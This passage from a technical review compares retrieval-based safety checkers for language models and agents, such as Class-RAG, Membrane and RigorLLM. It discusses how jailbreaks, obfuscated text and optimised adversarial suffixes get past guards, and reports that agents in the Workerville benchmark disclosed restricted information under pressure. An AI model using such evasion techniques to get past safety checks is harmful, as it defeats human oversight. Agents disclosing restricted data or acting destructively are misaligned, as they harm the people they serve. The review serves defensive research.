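| Harmful content, long inputs | Long | 0.722 | 0.894 |

A correct and a wrong answer to the same question have the same topic, and the sentence embeddings did little better than guessing at telling them apart. The activations separated short examples almost perfectly. The sentence embeddings did better on long harmful prompts. Ronchetti found that the harmful subject was usually recognisable throughout these prompts, which makes topic a good clue. The better choice seems to depend on whether the harm is apparent from the subject or only from how the parts of the text fit together. Agent records like the air-conditioning example are probably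 closer to the second kind, although Ronchetti didn't test any.

Long prompts also produced systematically different activations from short ones, so the short reference cases were all poor matches for long prompts. Using a separate set of 100 long cases for prompts above 256 tokens raised the AUROC for long harmful prompts from 0.554 to 0.722 without affecting short prompts. The effect of length is less certain for HaluBench, because all the short reference cases came from one of its six source datasets and the long inputs probably differed from them in origin as well.

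### Embeddings trained on moderation data

If general embeddings represent harm only faintly, training an embedding model on moderation data might help it represent harm more strongly. In Class-RAG, Chen and colleagues tried replacing DRAGON, which was trained for general retrieval, with WPIE, a small 4-layer model already trained on content moderation data. They compared both versions with a Llama-3-8B classifier that they fine-tuned to work without reference cases.

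The test used CoPro prompts in their original form and with eight kinds of alteration: changed capitals, added punctuation, added text, added spaces, merged words, look-alike characters, typing errors and split words. These alterations make searching harder because an embedding model processes familiar words and word pieces. If someone misspells "scalpel", the model gets different pieces and the embedding moves, perhaps towards cases unrelated to surgery.

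Chen and colleagues tested the three systems on prompts similar to the training data and on out-of-distribution prompts, which differed from it. On the out-of-distribution prompts, all three had an AUPRC of 1.000 on the original text and on versions with changed capitals, added punctuation or added spaces. Their scores differed on the other five alterations.

| Alteration | No retrieval | DRAGON | WPIE |
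|---|---|---|---|
| Added text | 0.886 | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| Merged words | 0.917 | 0.895 | 0.871 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.709 | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| Typing errors | 0.825 | 0.839 | 0.780 |
| Split words | 0.894 | 0.874 | 0.833 |
| Average, including the original text | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.901 |

Retrieval with WPIE did worse than no retrieval on average, and on four of these five alterations. DRAGON's small lead over no retrieval depends on look-alike characters. Without that alteration, no retrieval would average 0.940 and DRAGON 0.937. On the set similar to the training data, both kinds of retrieval did better than no retrieval, averaging 0.938 for DRAGON and 0.912 for WPIE, against 0.908. Retrieval therefore helped most clearly where the store was most likely to contain good matches.

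The perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the search works. Used alone as a classifier, WPIE scored only 0.570 on prompts with added punctuation, while Class-RAG, using WPIE's embeddings, scored 1.000 on the same prompts. Class-RAG's analyser receives the prompt as well as the cases, so it could evidently interpret the text whether or not the cases helped.

This evidence doesn't show that moderation training makes embeddings worse. WPIE also differs from DRAGON in size and wasn't built for retrieval, and either difference could explain its results. A fair test would compare the same embedding model before and after moderation training. Even if the training helped, the embeddings would reflect the policy behind the training labels. After a large policy change, the operator might have to retrain the embedding model and re-embed the store, which would remove some of the speed that makes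 retrieval attractive.

### Limits of one vector per text

Most of these systems compress a text of any length into one list of numbers. Some embedding models also ignore everything after a fixed length. The version of MiniLM in kNNGuard stops at 256 tokens. In Ronchetti's long HaluBench inputs, the question and answer always came after that point. An agent's record can easily be longer than 256 tokens, with the harmful step near the end.

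An embedding model that reads the whole text isn't always better. On long harmful prompts, Ronchetti replaced MiniLM with a model that could process all of each prompt, and the AUROC of the sentence embeddings fell from 0.894 to 0.847. Ronchetti's explanation is that a single vector for thousands of tokens dilutes whatever is important in a small part of them. This is plausible, though the two models also differ in other ways. Scoring the prompt at every 256 tokens and averaging the two highest scores raised the activations' AUROC from 0.722 to 0.828 but barely changed the sentence embeddings' result. This remedy also works only if a harmful part is recognisable on its own, which is often untrue of agent records.

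A fixed number of dimensions also limits which cases a search can return together. If five stored cases have the single numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as their embeddings, a search for the nearest two can return 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, but never 1 and 5. Only 4 of the 10 possible pairs can be returned. In 2025 Orion Weller and colleagues proved that, for any number of dimensions, with enough stored items some combinations can't be the top results for any query.

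More dimensions raise the limit, and small stores are well below it. If there are no more cases than dimensions, and no embedding is a weighted sum of the others, then for any chosen set of cases, some query can in principle rank that set on top. AgentAuditor's 24 cases at 512 dimensions should meet this condition easily, but its search can still fail if the embeddings represent the wrong things. A store of thousands, like Class-RAG's, could reach the limit, although it's hard to say how often a checker would need a set of cases that no query can put on top.

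Another problem with high-dimensional embeddings is *hubs*, stored cases that are among the nearest neighbours of very many inputs. With embeddings of length 1, the average cosine similarity between a stored case y and the inputs is y · m, where m is the average of the inputs' embeddings. A case that points in nearly the same direction as m therefore tends to have an advantage, whatever the input is about. In high dimensions, unrelated texts often have similar cosines to a given input, so even a small advantage can decide which of them are retrieved.

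A hub with a wrong verdict could affect a large share of the checker's decisions, while other cases might almost never be retrieved. An operator can find hubs by searching with a sample of ordinary inputs and counting how often each case comes back. The verdicts of the most frequent cases deserve a careful check. Another remedy is to subtract the average embedding from every embedding before comparing them, which removes much of the shared direction. kNNGuard does something similar with its activations, using the average of the stored cases. This works only if that average suits the new inputs. Ronchetti found that correcting long prompts by the average of short ones left a large offset, which helps explain why the activations did so badly on the long prompts.

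## How many cases to retrieve, and how to pick them

Once a search has ranked the stored cases by similarity, the operator still has to decide how many to pass to the analyser and whether to skip any. That decision can change the evidence a good deal while the input and the store stay the same. Take an invented example, in which a user asks, "How do I kill a Python process that will not stop?" This is an ordinary programming question, and the right verdict is safe. Suppose the store contains these six cases:

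| Similarity | Stored case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | How do I kill the antivirus process on a co-worker's laptop? | Unsafe |
| 0.84 | How do I force a frozen Java program to quit? | Safe |
| 0.81 | How do I kill a company's server so that it will not restart? | Unsafe |
| 0.80 | Write a Python script that stops every process on a school's computers. | Unsafe |
| 0.66 | How do I end a Python loop early? | Safe |
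| 0.61 | What does the "kill" command do in Linux? | Safe |

The analyser's evidence then depends on the selection rule:

| Rule | Unsafe cases | Safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearest 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Nearest 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Two nearest of each label | 2 | 2 |
| Similarity of at least 0.75 | 3 | 1 |

A neighbour vote would tie under the balanced rule and give the wrong verdict under all the others. A language model could do better, because the unsafe cases all involve interfering with someone else's computer, which this user hasn't mentioned. But with k = 1, the model gets only one case, an unsafe one that shares the words "kill" and "process" with the question, so it has no harmless case to compare.

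### What each rule leaves out

Taking the k nearest cases is the simplest rule, and it keeps the length of the analyser's prompt fairly predictable. But it ignores how near those cases are, so with k = 5 it retrieves the Python loop at 0.66 as well as the antivirus question at 0.86. It also passes on any imbalance in the store. If an operator collected cases about stopping processes mainly after attacks, harmless questions on the subject will retrieve mostly unsafe cases.

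Weighting a neighbour vote by distance, as kNNGuard does, makes the result slightly worse here. With this weighting, the five nearest cases give an unsafe score of 0.65, compared with 0.60 when every vote counts equally, because the nearest cases are mostly misleading.

Class-RAG's rule of retrieving equal numbers of cases per label ensures that the analyser gets both safe and unsafe cases, but it hides which label is more common among the nearest cases. In the Python example, the rule leaves out an unsafe case with a similarity of 0.80 and includes a safe one at 0.66. The analyser would get two of each whether nine of the ten nearest cases were unsafe or only one. An operator could restore some of this information by putting the similarities in the prompt. The template that Chen and colleagues used to generate training explanations includes each case's text, verdict and explanation, but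 not its similarity.

A similarity cut-off lets the number of cases vary with the quality of the matches. Any cut-off above 0.66 and up to 0.80 selects the same four cases here. At 0.85 only the antivirus question remains, and at 0.90 no cases remain, so the analyser has to judge the new question without any. That may be better when the store has nothing relevant. On the photo captions that Class-RAG's original store covered badly, the analyser did better with no cases than with four poor ones.

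A cut-off also means little without its scale. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, describe a guard for language models and agents that converts cosine similarity to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 − (1 − cos) / 2 = (1 + cos) / 2

The conversion leaves the order of the cases unchanged, but texts whose embeddings are at right angles now score 0.5 instead of 0. The six cases in the example would score between 0.805 and 0.93, so a cut-off of 0.75 would admit them all. Typical cosines also differ between embedding models, so an operator who changes the model has to choose the cut-off again.

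### Using matches to decide how carefully to check

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, combine a cut-off with a cap on the number of matches. Their system, DeepResearchGuard, protects research agents, which plan an investigation, search the web and write a report. Separate guards check the user's request, the plan, the sources and the finished report.

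Each guard starts by searching a memory of past cases. It keeps the most similar cases that meet a similarity threshold, up to a set number. Every stored case has a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1 from its earlier classification.

The retrieved cases also affect how much checking a new input gets. The system has standard, cautious and conservative modes, and Huang and colleagues give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 as example confidence levels a guard must reach in each to decide without a person. If a guard is 0.6 confident that a research plan is safe, its verdict stands in standard mode. But if a similar past case was high-risk or had an uncertain classification, the system switches to cautious mode and asks a person to confirm. This is a sensible way to use a doubtful precedent, because a simple vote among the cases would give it full weight.

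The method is weakest when no past case passes the cut-off. The system then gets no reason for caution from its memory, so an unfamiliar request may get less scrutiny than one that resembles a known risk. Other triggers for a stricter mode, such as high-risk keywords and severity that rises from one stage to the next, might all miss a new kind of harm. An operator could instead treat the lack of a match as a reason for more care.

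Huang and colleagues report that DeepResearchGuard raised the defence success rate by 16.53% and cut the refusal rate for harmless requests to 6%. These figures are for the whole system, including its four guards and human review, so they aren't evidence for any particular similarity cut-off or cap on the number of cases.

### Checking whether a match is relevant

Reranking, which AgentAuditor uses, applies a finer comparison to a longer list of candidates. In the Python example, comparing what each person is trying to do would probably move the questions about Java and the Python loop to the top. But a reranker can choose only from what the first search found, and it fills all k places even when none of the candidates fits.

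Choi and colleagues go further and have a language model reject irrelevant matches. Their store holds "cells" instead of ordinary reference cases. Each cell describes a way of attacking, with one set of conditions for blocking a request and another for allowing a harmless request that looks similar. For example, one cell blocks requests for details about weapons under a fictional or research pretext, but allows analytical requests with similar vocabulary, such as brainstorming defensive safety protocols. Because every cell includes both sets of conditions, the search can take the nearest cells without balancing labels.

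The system handles a new request in four steps:

1. It embeds the request and retrieves a pool of 15 nearby cells, three times its k of 5.
2. A language model called the critic marks each cell as applicable, possibly applicable or not applicable. It has to decide whether the attack strategy and the conditions for blocking really fit the request, or whether the two merely share some wording.
3. The system discards the cells marked as not applicable.
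4. A second call to a language model, the guard, judges the request with the remaining cells in its prompt.

Two fallback rules prevent an empty result. If the critic finds no cell that clearly applies, the guard gets the five nearest cells with the critic's marks attached. If filtering leaves nothing, the guard gets the two nearest cells. The guard can therefore receive cells that the critic has just rejected, which brings back some of the noise the critic was meant to remove.

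Choi and colleagues also limit the store to 200 cells, so a pool of 15 covers at least 7.5% of it. They reject a new cell if its cosine similarity to an existing one is above 0.85, which keeps near-copies of one cell from taking several of the five places.

They tested the system with and without the critic on HarmBench, which contains requests for harmful content, and AgentHarm, which contains harmful tasks for agents. Both tests also included harmless requests. The percentages below are averages over six kinds of jailbreak and the undisguised requests. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests blocked and the share of harmless ones allowed, so it isn't comparable with the F1 scores of other systems.

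| Test | Harmful requests allowed | Harmless requests refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, with critic | 9.1 | 3.5 | 93.4 |
| HarmBench, without critic | 12.7 | 2.6 | 91.7 |
| AgentHarm, with critic | 25.9 | 6.3 | 82.2 |
| AgentHarm, without critic | 28.9 | 8.8 | 78.6 |

On HarmBench, the critic helped only by blocking more attacks. The guard refused slightly more harmless requests with it than without it, which is surprising because filtering out superficial matches would be expected to help mainly by reducing false alarms, as it would with the Python question. Perhaps irrelevant cells distracted the guard from the relevant ones. On AgentHarm, the guard blocked more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests with the critic.

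The gains are modest, and the comparison doesn't include the variation between repeated runs. On single attacks, the standard deviation of the full system's F1 between runs was 0.2 to 2.0 points on HarmBench and 0.8 to 3.5 on AgentHarm. Averaging over seven conditions should reduce that variation, but the HarmBench gain of 1.7 points is still small enough to treat with caution.

The critic also accounts for 64% of the text that the models process for each request and 84% of the text they generate. Without it, the system took about 2.3 seconds per request on HarmBench and 2.4 on AgentHarm, and it still had a higher F1 than any rival guard that Choi and colleagues tested. An operator who needs quick answers might reasonably leave the critic out.

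Checking whether a case is relevant is close to judging whether the question is safe. To reject the antivirus case, the critic has to determine that the Python question involves nobody else's computer, which is almost the same as judging the question safe. If the critic wrongly rejects a case, the guard may never receive the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. In the main experiments the critic and the guard were the same model, Qwen3-8B, so they probably make many of the same mistakes.

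### What the evidence shows about k

Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG with 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 cases, always with equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones. The table gives the average AUPRC over the original text and its eight altered versions.

| Cases retrieved | I2P++ | UD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.303 | 0.932 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.965 |
| 4 | 0.677 | 0.974 |
| 6 | 0.715 | 0.978 |
| 8 | 0.721 | 0.980 |

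Retrieving one safe and one unsafe case gave most of the benefit. On I2P++, the first pair added 0.329 and the next three pairs together added 0.089, of which the last pair contributed only 0.006. Chen and colleagues conclude that the improvement levels off at around 8 cases. They add that each extra case lengthens the prompt and increases the computation needed for a verdict, while a larger store adds comparatively little.

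The results for four cases match those of the store with the 1,691 added cases, so this test used a store that covered both datasets well. A larger k is unlikely to help if the store contains few suitable cases, as was true of the original store on I2P++.

Luo and colleagues found a much sharper limit with AgentAuditor. On R-Judge, they compared using the 3 nearest cases with using all 24 cases in the store. The table also includes two runs without cases. In one, the model gave its verdict directly, and in the other it first reasoned step by step, as AgentAuditor does. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, for 266 safe and 298 unsafe records.

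| Cases in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Safe records flagged | Unsafe records missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct verdict | 81.21 | 54 | 52 |
| None, step-by-step reasoning | 77.84 | 94 | 31 |
| All 24 | 71.99 | 113 | 45 |
| 3 nearest | 96.10 | 11 | 11 |

With all 24 cases, the model was about 9 points less accurate than it was alone, mainly because it flagged twice as many safe records. Some of this drop came from step-by-step reasoning, which had already raised false alarms from 54 to 94 without any cases. Compared with that reasoning-only run, adding the 24 cases lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

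Irrelevance can't be the whole explanation, because even three randomly chosen cases gave an accuracy of 82.80%. The amount of material probably mattered too, since the model had to find the few helpful cases in a very long prompt containing 24 agent records and their reasoning. The comparison jumps from 3 cases to 24, so it doesn't show where the decline begins.

These results don't contradict Class-RAG's, because the two tests differ in several ways that affect how much an extra case helps:

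- **Training.** Class-RAG's analyser learned from thousands of prompts that each came with two safe and two unsafe cases. Half of the cases always had the wrong label for the prompt, so it had to learn when to disregard a case. AgentAuditor's model had no such training. Class-RAG's analyser also continued to improve with 6 and 8 cases, although it had trained only with 4.
- **Selection.** Eight cases are less than 0.1% of Class-RAG's enlarged store of 8,741, so even the last of them may be a close match. AgentAuditor's 24 cases are its entire store and include the least similar case as well as the most similar.
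- **Balance.** Class-RAG's cases are always half safe and half unsafe, while a prompt with all of AgentAuditor's cases has whatever mix the clustering produced.
- **Length.** A Class-RAG case is only a few sentences long, while an AgentAuditor case can run to several pages.

AUPRC may also hide a similar problem in Class-RAG. If extra cases raised every unsafe score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUPRC would not change, but an operator with a fixed cut-off would get more false alarms. Accuracy would then fall, as it did for AgentAuditor. Separating these explanations would require testing trained and untrained analysers on one large store, with balanced and unbalanced sets of several sizes, and reporting both AUPRC and accuracy.

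Most systems that put cases in a language model's prompt use 3 to 5. AgentAuditor uses 3, Class-RAG and Safety Context Retrieval use 4, and Membrane uses 5. A neighbour vote can easily use more, and kNNGuard uses 13 per layer. For an untrained analyser, 3 to 5 cases seems a reasonable starting point. The operator should also test the analyser with no cases, and count false alarms and missed harms separately.

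### Cases that are too close

If the store already contains the input being judged, the search returns it with a cosine similarity of 1 and its stored verdict, which the analyser can copy. This does no harm in live use, where an exact match with a correct verdict is the best evidence available, but in a test it makes the checker look better than it is.

The same problem can arise in training. Chen and colleagues took Class-RAG's original store from the prompts they used to train the analyser, and they don't describe any step to stop a training prompt from retrieving itself. Without such a step, about one training prompt in nine would have had its own entry, with the correct verdict, among its four retrieved cases. That might train the analyser to rely too much on very close matches. It wouldn't leak the test prompts' answers, because those prompts came from a separate part of the dataset.

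Removing exact copies isn't always enough. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that puts AI agents in a simulated workplace. (Hanjun Luo also led the work on AgentAuditor.) Each of its 210 tasks appears under 16 sets of conditions, giving 3,360 test situations. The conditions vary the supervisor's behaviour, the attitudes of other agents and the agent's own memories. Three judges with access to a memory assess whether the agent disclosed restricted information, carried out a destructive operation or did its work badly. People have checked the judges' reliability.

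The agent has the same goal and environment in all 16 versions of a task, so the records are likely to have very similar embeddings, but the right verdicts can differ. Across the benchmark, agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases when no condition encouraged bad behaviour, and in 60.1% when two did. If a judge's memory contained other versions of the same task, they would probably be the top search results, and some would have the wrong verdict for the record being judged.

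A fair test of a judge on new tasks would therefore exclude every stored version of the task being judged, not just the same episode. The search should exclude these versions before it picks the nearest cases. Otherwise they could be all it picks, and removing them afterwards would leave the judge with no cases.

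## How the analyser uses the retrieved cases

The same retrieved cases can lead to different verdicts, depending on how the analyser uses them. For the question about killing a Python process, three of the five nearest cases were labelled unsafe and two were labelled safe. An analyser can count those labels, combine the count with a language model's own score, or have a language model read the cases before it judges the question.

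### Counting the labels

A neighbour vote blocks an input when the share of unsafe labels among the nearest cases is above a cut-off. For the Python question that share is 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.5 wrongly blocks it. The mistake is easy to trace because the verdict depends only on five labels, which a moderator can look up.

A vote also has an advantage against attackers, who often add wording that persuades a language model to treat a harmful request as harmless. Computing the vote doesn't involve following instructions, so extra wording can affect the result only by moving the input's embedding towards other cases.

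### Adding a model's own score

An early system that combined a neighbour vote with a language model's judgement was RigorLLM, which Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RigorLLM*, tested on ordinary prompts and on jailbreaks. It scores each prompt twice:

1. The neighbours give a probability for each category of harm and for "harmless".
2. Llama Guard, a Meta model fine-tuned for moderation, gives its own probabilities without access to the neighbours.
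3. The system takes a weighted average of the two sets.
4. It adds up the averages for the harmful categories and blocks the prompt if the total is above a cut-off.

With a weight α between 0 and 1, the average is

p = α × p(neighbours) + (1 − α) × p(model)

If α is 0.5 and the model gives the Python question a 0.10 probability of being unsafe, the combined score is 0.35, and the system lets the question through.

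The average can also correct the model. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a fake news website about a political candidate and adds a string of odd characters optimised to get past language models. Llama Guard gave this prompt a 0.073 probability of being unsafe, while the estimate from the neighbours was 0.938. With equal weights the average is about 0.51, barely enough to block the prompt at a cut-off of 0.5, so the verdict can depend on α. Yuan and colleagues tried many values of α and k and kept those that performed best.

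They also removed each part in turn. The middle column below gives F1 on a set of ordinary prompts from OpenAI. The last column gives the range of detection rates for 100 harmful requests under four optimised attacks.

| Version | F1, ordinary prompts | Attacked prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 0.738 | 65–79% |
| RigorLLM without neighbours | 0.765 | 72–81% |
| RigorLLM without Llama Guard's score | 0.731 | 99–100% |
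| Full RigorLLM | 0.791 | 99–100% |

Combining Llama Guard's score with the neighbours' score worked better than using either alone on ordinary prompts, but on attacked prompts it did no better than the neighbours' score alone. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the odd characters in attacked prompts change the model's output but not the request's meaning, so its embedding stays close to the original. This is plausible, but the attack test contained no harmless prompts, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The harmless reference cases were 1,000 factual questions and 80 general queries, so the embedding of a harmless instruction followed by odd characters might also have been closer to the harmful cases.

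The two scores aren't fully independent either, because RigorLLM takes its embeddings from Llama Guard's hidden activations. RigorLLM also generates artificial reference cases near the real harmful ones and stores them only as embeddings. These cases have no text, so they can be used in a vote but not read by a language model.

### Putting the cases in the prompt

Class-RAG, AgentAuditor and Membrane put the retrieved cases in a language model's prompt, where they change which answer is most probable. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Unlike a vote, the model can use the content of the cases as well as their labels.

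However, the model also reads the attacker's text. Yuan and colleagues give an example from NeMo Guardrails, an Nvidia toolkit that can add retrieved examples to a model's prompt. The search correctly returned examples of requests for misinformation, but the new request ended in an optimised string, and the model classed it as an ordinary task. With a combined score, the retrieved examples would still have counted towards the verdict. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, but it shows that the model can misjudge a request even when the search returns the right cases.

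Retrieval-Augmented Defense, a jailbreak detector presented at the ACL language-processing conference in 2026, retrieves known attacks and has the model use them to infer the request behind a disguised prompt. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a retired locksmith teaches his grandson to open a neighbour's front door. If the nearest known attacks also use fiction as a cover, the model might infer that the user is asking how to break into a house, a request that is much easier to judge than the story around it.

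The analyser may infer a harmful request when the user really is writing a novel. Retrieval-Augmented Defense lets the operator set the balance between safety and usefulness, so a fiction-writing service could tolerate more doubtful prompts than a homework helper for children. Making this adjustable is sensible because the same inferred request can be much more likely on one service than on another.

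### When the cases conflict with the model's training

A model's training can lead it to a different verdict from the one its retrieved cases support. In Class-RAG, Chen and colleagues tested this by reversing every label in the store, so that safe cases were labelled unsafe and vice versa. They also removed the explanations, which would have contradicted the new labels. If the analyser relied only on the retrieved cases, nearly all its verdicts should have reversed.

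| Correct verdict | Prompts | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,184 | 8,142 (99.49%) |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 1,115 (12.29%) |

(These prompts add up to 17,260, although the paper gives the size of the test set as 16,344.)

The analyser almost always followed the reversed cases when they pointed towards "unsafe" and seldom when they pointed towards "safe". Chen and colleagues attribute this to the safety training of Llama 3, the analyser's underlying model, which they believe has memorised unsafe content.

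The analyser may instead have learned to answer "unsafe" whenever the evidence was mixed, which would explain the results equally well. With the reversed store, every prompt still came with two cases of each label, but the labels clashed with the content of the cases, and the analyser called 93% of all prompts unsafe. Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning could have taught it to respond this way to mixed evidence, since they trained it on prompts like those in the test. Repeating the experiment on a base model without safety training would help to distinguish the two explanations.

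Whatever the cause, the result limits what an operator can do by editing the store. Adding unsafe cases should be effective for blocking something new, but adding safe cases may not be enough to permit something the analyser already classifies as harmful, such as the surgical scenes. Safe cases probably work better where the analyser does not lean strongly towards either judgement. Class-RAG's large improvement on photo captions came after Chen and colleagues added cases from the same datasets, more than half of them safe.

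Class-RAG's analyser was trained to use retrieved cases, but most general-purpose judges are not. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that labelled examples have little effect on these judges. They tested 13 judges, including three built for moderation; most were models from 2024 and 2025. Each judge received no examples, 2 to 4 correctly labelled examples, or 2 to 4 examples with the labels swapped.

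There were three test sets. MultilingualPrompts has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. NovelPrompts has 194 English prompts that depend on slang or events too recent to be in most of the judges' training data. The third is a sample of 1,000 items from SORRY-Bench, where the judge decides whether a model complied with an unsafe request. The table gives average F1.

| Examples in the prompt | MultilingualPrompts | NovelPrompts | SORRY-Bench |
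|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Correct labels | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Swapped labels | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

On the first two sets, swapping the correct labels lowered the judges' performance by only 0.01 to 0.02, and they still did slightly better than with no examples. The larger drop on SORRY-Bench came mainly from a few of the weakest judges. Alloula and colleagues drew the examples at random, so most of them probably had little to do with the prompt. Close matches might have helped or hurt more, but the experiment doesn't test that.

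Factual information helped more than labels. Average F1 on NovelPrompts rose by 0.06 when the prompt included a short explanation of the unfamiliar slang or event. Similar explanations gave no consistent benefit on MultilingualPrompts, probably because most judges could already interpret the regional terms. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on prompts with rarer words. A stored case may therefore be most useful when its explanation contains a fact the model lacks, such as the meaning of a new name for a drug.

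Alloula and colleagues also changed the written policy. One version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even in neutral information. On MultilingualPrompts, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. Most judges scored above 95% with an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, so a general inability to follow instructions doesn't explain the shortfall.

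The judges became more flexible when Alloula and colleagues removed the word "safety" and asked for "category 1" or "category 2" under the same definitions. On MultilingualPrompts, the judges responded more than twice as strongly to the policy changes. Accuracy under the changed policies rose in eight of ten comparisons, but in one of the other two it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, so rewording isn't a reliable fix. An operator could try neutral labels on the reference cases too, although Alloula and colleagues didn't test this.

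Judges also differed a great deal in how they responded to policy changes. GPT-5.2 was consistently one of the most responsive and Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of the least. Responsiveness had no clear relationship with accuracy, so a high benchmark score is a poor guide to whether a model will use a case store. A more direct check is to swap the labels on the retrieved cases for a sample of inputs and count how many verdicts change. If almost none do, the store is having little effect.

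### How closely a model resembles a neighbour vote

A model that reads the nearest cases may do much the same as a vote. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared three language models with two simple classifiers on six text classification tasks. The classifiers were a neighbour vote and logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number in the embedding and turns the weighted sum into a probability. For each test item, all five used the same examples, the nearest by cosine similarity.

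Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still make different mistakes, so Narnoli and Surdeanu also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two classifiers agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table gives accuracy with 20 examples and the kappa between the neighbour vote and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024.

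| Task | Neighbour vote | Logistic regression | GPT-4o-mini | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| News topics (News Category) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Offensive language (SemEval-2019) | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Implicitly offensive language | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Human or machine-written text | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.02 |

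In the last row, all three had the same accuracy, but the vote and the model agreed no more often than chance. They agreed most on news topics, where similar texts usually have the same label.

Narnoli and Surdeanu argue that language models behave like classifiers such as a neighbour vote or logistic regression when the retrieved examples are relevant, and rely on what they learned in training when the examples aren't. The models agreed slightly more with the neighbour vote than with logistic regression. Narnoli and Surdeanu also had people judge how relevant the examples were, then correlated relevance with agreement, measured by kappa, across the six tasks. For GPT-4o-mini and the neighbour vote, the correlation was 0.56 with one example, 0.73 with 10 and 0.80 with 20.

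These correlations are in the expected direction, but each is based on only six tasks. With so few data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the three does. Narnoli and Surdeanu also acknowledge that they haven't shown that relevance causes the agreement, and that a non-linear classifier might resemble the models more closely than logistic regression does.

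When relevant examples are available, they recommend replacing the language model with a neighbour vote, which takes much less computation. This suits a topic filter better than a safety checker. The model and the vote often disagreed on both offensive-language tasks, which are the closest to safety checking. A more cautious arrangement, roughly the one GuardrailAgent uses, is to rely on the vote only for very close matches and use a model for everything else.

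### Copying and the order of the cases

*Copying* happens when a model repeats the label of a very similar example without checking whether it applies. In the Python example, a model that copied the nearest case would answer "unsafe", because the Python question shares so many words with the stored question about a co-worker's antivirus program. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described components of language models, called induction heads, that may contribute to copying. They find earlier text that resembles the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. In a prompt full of reference cases, a verdict follows each text, so induction heads could make the model more likely to repeat the verdict of a similar case.

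Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CLL-RetICL*, tried to reduce copying by changing which examples the model receives. They found cases in which the nearest examples led to a wrong answer while a random selection led to the right one. The misleading examples often lay closer to the name of the opposite label than to their own. Their method therefore adds a second term to the similarity score. With two labels, it simplifies to

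score = sim(input, case) + w × [sim(case, own label) − sim(case, other label)]

Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings, and w sets the weight of the second term. Suppose w is 1. An unsafe case with a similarity of 0.90 to the input, 0.20 to the word "unsafe" and 0.30 to the word "safe" scores 0.80. Another unsafe case, with similarities of 0.84, 0.35 and 0.25, scores 0.94 and moves ahead of it. The method then picks the same number of cases for each label.

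Lin and colleagues compared it with taking the nearest examples regardless of label, and with taking an equal number of the nearest examples from each label. The figures are average accuracies (%) for three language models.

| Task | Nearest | Nearest of each label | Lin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 72.38 | 80.83 | 82.26 |
| Emotion | 67.23 | 67.53 | 72.88 |
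| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.24 | 93.27 | 95.28 |
| News topic | 92.89 | 90.63 | 91.47 |

For news topics, using just the nearest examples worked best. For grammar, it scored about 8 points worse than using a balanced set, perhaps because two sentences can be almost identical when only one is grammatical. Safety judgements can have the same problem, as the surgeon sentences show, so the result somewhat supports Class-RAG's balanced retrieval. But Lin and colleagues didn't measure how often a model copied a label, so less copying is only one possible reason for the gains. Their scoring method would also need an embedding model that places harmful texts near the word "unsafe", and general embeddings probably represent harm too faintly for that.

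The order of the cases can also matter. In 2021 Tony Zhao and colleagues reported that GPT-3 tended to repeat the labels of the last examples in its prompt. The next year, Yao Lu and colleagues found that reordering the same few examples could change some models' accuracy from near the best known to little better than guessing. Newer models may be less sensitive, but an operator can't assume so.

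Chen and colleagues' template for generating Class-RAG's training explanations always lists two unsafe cases followed by two safe ones. An analyser trained with a fixed order can learn to allow for it, though their experiments don't test a different order. An untrained analyser hasn't had the training to learn this. Always putting the nearest case last may make the analyser more likely to copy that case's label, because it appears just before the new input. A simple check is to run a sample of inputs twice, with the cases in opposite orders. If the verdict changes, the order has decided it, and a person should probably review the input.

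### What written reasoning adds

A verdict alone doesn't show which part of a case made it unsafe, which matters most for agent records because they can run to several pages. If the air-conditioning record has only the label "unsafe", a model might conclude that agents shouldn't control heating and cooling at all. If the record also includes the reasoning, the model can identify the fault as failing to check the weather and look for a similar unchecked condition in the new record.

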